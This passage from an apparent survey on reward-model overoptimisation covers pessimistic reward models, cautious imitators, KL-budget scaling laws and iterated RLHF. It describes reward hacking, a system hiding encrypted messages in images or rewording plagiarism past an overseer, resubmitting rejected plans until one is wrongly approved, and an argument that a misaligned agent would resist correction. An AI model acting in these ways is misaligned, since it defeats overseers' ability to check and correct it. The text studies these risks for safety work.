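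They also tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 draws from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unassisted model, with margins of about 1 point.

| Size of reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
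| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where it turned a loss into roughly no change. It made no real difference with the two largest reward models. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but did not look for the best N. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did well because each answer was either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs.

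Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward model. They start with an ordinary one and continue training it to minimise

(its score for best-of-n responses − its score for reference responses) + β · (its error in predicting human comparisons).

The current reward model selects the best-of-n responses. If no comparison supports a response's high score, training can lower the score without making the reward model's predictions worse. If people did prefer responses of that kind, lowering the score would make the predictions worse, so the score stays high. A larger β makes the reward model less pessimistic.

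On a summarisation task, summaries selected with the pessimistic reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for those selected with the ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy against the pessimistic model by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data but generally matched or beat current methods, including a policy trained with the chi-squared penalty. So on this task, a large distance from the base policy did not mean that the scores were unreliable.

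But the extra training corrects only the errors that best-of-n selection finds. A stronger search might find others, and the theoretical guarantee covers only policies that use best-of-n selection. The result on summaries is encouraging but doesn't show that an agent with more options could safely do without a limit on distance.

A reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes about a response before scoring it, can also be used to estimate where the model is uncertain. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a response more the further its features are from average, measured in standard deviations of a trusted model's responses. If two features are uncorrelated, a response that is one standard deviation from average on the first and ten on the second receives about ten times the penalty of a response that is one standard deviation from average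 on the first alone. The reasoning is that data in which a feature hardly varies provide little evidence about how that feature affects a response's value. Flattery would escape this penalty if the trusted model's responses already varied widely in how flattering they were.

Uncertainty can also control when to apply a KL penalty. *GARDO* (2025) does this for models that generate images. With a proxy that rewards readable text in images, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score but made the images worse. A KL penalty on every image can prevent this, but it often slows learning and reduces exploration. *GARDO* instead uses the uncertainty to decide how much of the penalty to apply, so that unusual images need not be penalised where the score is reliable.

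### Staying near clear examples

An AI system can also be cautious about how it interprets a goal. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may accept a screwdriver that is too tiny to use but cheaper to make. They wanted the system to use a *conservative concept*, which excludes strange borderline cases like this one.

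The strictest possible concept would include only the 10,000 examples themselves. The system could then make nothing, because it cannot copy any of them exactly. Taylor and colleagues suggest a middle course of accepting an object only if it is unambiguously a screwdriver. A pessimistic way to do this is to keep many rules that fit the examples and require an object to satisfy all of them.

Excessive caution is hard to avoid here too. Suppose the system measures 20 independent features and requires each to fall within the range of the middle 95% of examples. Only 36% of real screwdrivers would pass, and with 100 features fewer than 1% would. The system therefore has to identify which features matter, and a learned summary of the important ones may miss some of them.

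Training a second network to tell new screwdrivers from the examples doesn't solve the problem either. If the factory lacks the exact shades of paint in the examples, the network can reject every new screwdriver because of its colour. Taylor and colleagues leave open whether any general concept of "conservative" matches people's intuitions.

### When to ask

When a system reaches the limit of what it can judge, it can leave things as they are, hand the decision to a person, or ask a question and then continue. It needs a rule for choosing among these options because pessimism alone may give it no reason to ask.

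Suppose the factory owner can tell the controller which of the three original value functions is correct, but the delay reduces the value of any plan by 0.5. The controller would then choose the best plan for that function, worth 40, 7 or 6 before the reduction. Asking therefore yields 5.5 in the worst case, whereas adding a shift without asking guarantees 6, so a strictly pessimistic controller doesn't ask. A controller that averages over the three functions does ask, because it expects 17.2 from asking and only 8.3 from its best plan without asking.

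In *KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows", the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a parable about a neural network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would ask a person as soon as it saw an American tank in bright sunshine.

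If one of k hypotheses is always right, each answer eliminates at least one of the others, so the learner asks at most k − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. But 30 yes-or-no features allow about a billion combinations, and treating each as a separate hypothesis makes the limit on questions too high to be useful. Taylor and colleagues said in 2016 that efficient methods existed only for simple classes of hypotheses. They also warned that the guarantee, like pessimism, requires a correct hypothesis in the set.

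### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed a pessimistic imitator in 2022, and Cohen and colleagues later proposed it as a base policy for reinforcement learning. It ranks many models of how a trusted person behaves, from most to least probable. It keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

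Suppose the imitator has kept three models of a control-room operator.

| Action | Model A (60% likely) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close the valve | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.4 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models and so presses the button 4% of the time. An optimiser could exploit that 4% chance despite a KL penalty. The pessimistic imitator never presses the button, because two of its models give zero probability to the operator pressing it.

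If one of the models is exactly right, and α is less than δ times its prior probability, the imitator keeps that model forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000. While the imitator keeps the correct model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the person is therefore no greater than its KL divergence from the imitator. Any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will never take an action that the person would never take.

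Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The pessimistic imitator forbids any action that the person might never take, given the available evidence, whereas an ordinary imitator permits any action it cannot rule out.

The imitator also needs help less often as time passes. If we cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results over infinitely many steps, the total is finite. If the total is 5, for example, the imitator can have a 10% or greater chance of asking on at most 5,000 steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a question at a critical moment when nobody is available.

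Nobody can run this imitator exactly, because it would have to consider too many models, and Cohen and colleagues have no tested approximation. They suggest an ensemble might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of ensembles shared errors, which justifies that reluctance.

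### Choosing what to fall back on

Pessimism also depends on what the designer compares each option with. Human comparisons reveal only differences in value, so we can add a different constant to each possible value function without changing how well it fits them. These constants can change which option has the best worst case, though not which has the best average.

Suppose we measure every plan in the factory table relative to the mortgage plan. On the three value functions, the extra shift is then worth −32, 2 and 26, last month's plan is worth −35, 0 and 25, and the mortgage plan is worth 0 on all three. The mortgage plan now has the best worst case, so the pessimistic controller mortgages the building. In general, a pessimist leaves its reference option only for one that scores higher on every plausible value function.

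Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points against which their robot could measure rewards. If the robot uses its starting position, it tends to stay still when very uncertain. If it uses the average features of its training behaviour, it tries to behave as it did in training. The training average worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

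Staying still is a safe default on a lawn, but not for a car on a level crossing. Repeating a familiar action can also be dangerous if circumstances have changed, such as when an insulin pump gives yesterday's dose to a patient who has stopped eating. Designers therefore have to check that the fallback is safe in the unfamiliar situations that trigger it, which are the ones they know least about.

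### When the overseer cannot judge

Asking a human overseer helps only if the overseer can answer well. People have no settled view on some questions, such as those raised by Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears. Other questions have a correct answer that the overseer can't find.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels and might copy an existing book, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. The overseer may be far more intelligent than the system and still miss the plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book was copied. Similarly, a system that draws cats could hide an encrypted message in the least significant parts of the image. Without the key, even the most intelligent overseer has no effective way to tell the message from random noise.

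One proposal is for the system to submit a report with each action. A system that writes a novel, for example, could list the books it drew on. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it exposes a fault that lowers the action's score. Taylor and colleagues don't know what form such reports should take in general, since a list of books would reveal plagiarism but not a message hidden in the text.

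Letting the system revise and resubmit rejected plans creates a further problem. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 100. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful versions is approved is 63%. The system has then searched for errors in the overseer's judgement, even if no single submission was meant to deceive. A rejection therefore has to cover close variants of the plan as well, and the designers need a way to recognise them that the system can't get around.

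## How wide the supported region can be, and what staying inside it costs

All of these methods keep a system near options that people have checked, so the system can improve only as far as the checking allows. Aouad and colleagues worked out this limit for a reward model that learns from M comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats from the base policy. The greatest possible gain in true value grows roughly as √(min{K, log M}), so increasing the larger of K and log M does not raise the limit.

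### How much optimisation the data can support

In their model, every possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant. People compare M pairs, which they choose without knowing the prompt or anything about the values. The base policy also knows nothing about value. Any policy that uses the comparisons then gains at most

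σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways. The first uses only the divergence. By a standard inequality, moving K nats from the base policy can raise the average value by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The second term comes from the normal distribution of values under the base policy. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

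The other limit depends only on the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the best relevant response in the data, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

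Suppose σ is 1, p is 1% and people make 10,000 comparisons. The data then limit the gain to 3.3. A policy with a budget of 2 nats can gain at most 2.0, so more comparisons would not help. The two limits are equal at 5.3 nats, and raising the budget further would not help without more data.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of this bound when both budgets are large. They conclude that K should grow as log(pM). The table illustrates this, ignoring small constants.

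| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Matching KL budget (nats) | Greatest gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 7.4 |

Doubling the number of comparisons allows only 0.7 nats more divergence. Squaring the number doubles the allowed divergence but multiplies the gain by only 1.4, so doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons takes a trillion comparisons. Under this rule, the number of draws in best-of-N selection can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

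### Does the law hold for real reward models?

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any N.

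For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

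Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The researchers also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer cannot normally see. Nobody knows p for a real system, and if p is a thousand times smaller than a developer thinks, the right budget is 6.9 nats lower. The law is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

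It also describes averages and assumes there are no rare disasters. In the earlier example, 1 option in 1,000 scores 100 but is worth −10. Suppose a designer collects 100 comparisons, all of them relevant. They cover 200 options, and there is an 82% chance that none of these is faulty, in which case the data cannot correct the mistake. The rule would allow 4.6 nats, or about 270 draws. Expected true value peaks at 35 draws, and by 270 it has fallen to about −0.2, slightly worse than a random draw.

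### Retraining on new outputs

In the model, learning that one response is good provides no information about any other. Real responses resemble one another, so developers can move the policy a little, compare its new responses and retrain the reward model before moving further. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more comparisons of the old responses are no substitute. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. Once the policy has moved, a different approximation would be better, and training on the old responses would not find it, even with unlimited data.

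Repeated rounds are common in practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that developers have used them for Claude and Llama models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes single-pass training as rare in production.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model compared the current policy's responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base policy. When every round restarted from the base policy, by the fourth round the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences. This held even for proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the freshness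 of the data matters as well as the amount. Proxies trained on all the comparisons so far did better still.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula for refreshing a reward model k times also gives diminishing returns. The predicted gain is proportional to log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units and the fourth adds 0.29. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the base policy every time.

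Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. With one such method, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who continues the same policy therefore has to stop each round before the gold score starts to fall, because the next reward model may not repair the damage. Restarting avoids this problem but discards the policy's progress.

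Retraining can also leave a proxy open to exploits its developers already know about. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on the exploits they had discovered, but this did not prevent further exploitation. Their method instead adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A second model then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalty that applies.

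A 35-billion-parameter model was trained on two tasks, with outside benchmarks used to estimate true quality. In clinical counselling, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 with the reward model alone, and from 3.92 to 3.80 with penalties added. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later fall, but did not eliminate it.

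This method is suited to habits that become common. A new penalty requires evidence from at least two prompts among the 32 responses in a check. If an exploit appears in 1 response in 1,000, only about one check in 2,000 will meet that requirement. A run of 200 steps includes about 40 checks, so it would usually miss the exploit.

### Learning preferences continuously

The rounds can be much shorter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a number of batches. The researchers avoided this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Their best version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses that estimate to choose which responses to compare.

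Asghari and colleagues trained a policy of 9 billion parameters with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched what conventional training achieved with 200,000. Aouad and colleagues' law implies that ten times as much data supports about 2.3 nats more divergence, so choosing comparisons well may allow about that much more. Asghari and colleagues also expect a million comparisons to match a billion, but this is an extrapolation. A large reward model replaced human raters and also judged the results, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so its mistakes went undetected.

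*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests continuing to learn people's preferences while a system is in use, but leaves the conditions under which this prevents catastrophe to future work. It is likely to help only when mistakes are small, reversible and quick to show up. Suppose the owner of the bottle factory lets the controller raise output by 5% a month and checks the accounts each time. Output would take 29 months to grow from 100,000 bottles to 400,000. If people will buy only 130,000, the owner finds out in the sixth month, with about 4,000 bottles left over. But he cannot demolish the old furnaces 5% at a time and rebuild them if sales disappoint.

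Widening the supported region also requires that the new judgements be right. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found that retraining the reward model let search agents improve for longer, but their progress still levelled off after several rounds. The paper attributes this to the reward model's limited ability to verify answers. The supported region can therefore grow only as far as there is a way to tell good results from bad ones.

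### What a limit gives up

Staying inside the region means giving up good options outside it. In Aouad and colleagues' model, this loss is fairly small. When there is plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of the budget, so halving the budget reduces the gain by 29%, and a quarter of the budget still achieves half the gain.

Caution loses much more value if a few options are worth far more than all the others. Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate, but a cautious designer draws 100 options instead of 10,000. If values are normally distributed, the best option is worth 2.5 on average instead of 3.9, a loss of about 35%. If instead the chance of a value above v is 1/v², the best option is worth about 18 on average instead of 177, a loss of 90%. Scientific research may be closer to the second case, since a few discoveries account for much of its value.

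Some of the most valuable tasks are ones nobody knows how to do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer when the designer doesn't know the cure. A base policy that imitates people would almost never produce one. If it produced one once in a trillion attempts, a policy that always did would have a divergence of 27.6 nats from it. By the scaling law, supporting that much divergence takes about a trillion relevant comparisons.

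Testing results directly can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Chemists can measure whether a molecule binds to its target even if none of them could have designed it. Baldo and colleagues point out that rewards a program can verify, such as answer checks in mathematics, allow much longer optimisation than reward models trained on preferences. But a test extends the supported region only for what it measures. A molecule that passes the binding test may still be poisonous, and searching hard for strong binding does nothing to rule that out. Clinical trials can detect many such problems, but they take years, so staying inside the region can also mean a long delay.

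### Competitors who accept no limit

A developer that stays inside the supported region may lose customers to one that does not. This depends on who suffers from overoptimisation and how soon. In the counselling and writing experiments, too much optimisation made the product worse, so a developer that noticed and stopped earlier would have had an advantage. Competition pushes developers past the limit mainly when the harm is rare or delayed, or falls on people other than their customers.

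Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. If both limit their systems, or neither does, each earns 5. If only one limits its system, the other takes the whole market. Each unlimited system creates a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost society 1,000, of which its developer would bear 20. Dropping the limit always earns a developer 5 more and adds only 0.2 to its own expected losses, so both drop it. They still split the market equally, but society now has an expected loss of 20. Requiring both to keep the limit would remove that loss, and would be worthwhile unless customers lost more than 20 from using weaker systems.

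In this example, one developer's restraint removes at most half of the risk, and less if its former customers' money lets the rival build more powerful systems. A developer might argue that it can do more for safety by staying in the market, but its rival can argue the same.

### The case for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument has four steps:

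1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective. The network cannot represent every solution, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best network.
2. The objective is itself only an approximation of what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can cause true value to fall, and nobody can work out in advance where the fall begins.
4. A capable agent with the wrong goal has reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and resist correction, so the failure could be irreversible.

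They suggest that developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the network's capacity so that it cannot be optimised beyond some point. They give no number for either limit.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, although imperfect training can also protect people. Maier and colleagues recommend early stopping, one of the sources of error in step 1, because a system that pursues a bad objective less effectively may do less harm.

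Step 3 is less certain. Maier and colleagues think a harmful fall is the plausible default, partly because a general-purpose system's errors can grow in so many directions that they probably have a heavier tail than true value does. But they also think nobody can measure that tail, which is a reason to be unsure whether a fall will happen. The theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, and in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's models the thinner tail was more harmful.

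If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can know whether a proposed limit leaves any margin. Figures from one setting are little help in another. Wolf and colleagues' first policies collapsed at about 200 nats under reinforcement learning, while best-of-N selection with 8,192 draws uses only 8. On ordinary tasks, developers can find the breaking point by going past it and then returning to an earlier version, but they could not go back after an irreversible loss of control.

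Irreversibility is therefore the strongest part of the case for a limit. Suppose a limit sacrifices 29 units of a possible gain of 100, and exceeding it might cause a permanent loss of 10,000. The limit is worthwhile if it prevents a risk of more than 0.29%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is smaller than this would take about 1,000 trials without a disaster, and nobody could safely run them. But a limit that gives up more has to prevent a larger risk. If this one also ruled out a cure worth 1,000, it would have to prevent a risk of about 10% to be worthwhile.

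This is a reason not to use one uniform cap. A cap that applied equally to proving theorems and to running a power grid would sacrifice a lot of value where results are easy to check. Restricting capacity could also backfire if it applied to the evaluator, because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. A policy would sacrifice less value if it were strict about actions that are irreversible and hard to evaluate, and allowed more optimisation where people can check a result before anyone relies on it.

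General-purpose systems make that policy harder to apply, because skills carry over between tasks. A network that learns to plan and write code on problems with reliable tests can use those skills on tasks that nobody has checked. Developers would then have to limit what the system may do as well as how they train it. A limit on training would also have to apply to competitors. Inspectors would need a way to compare optimisation pressure across companies that use different methods, and KL divergence does not provide one.
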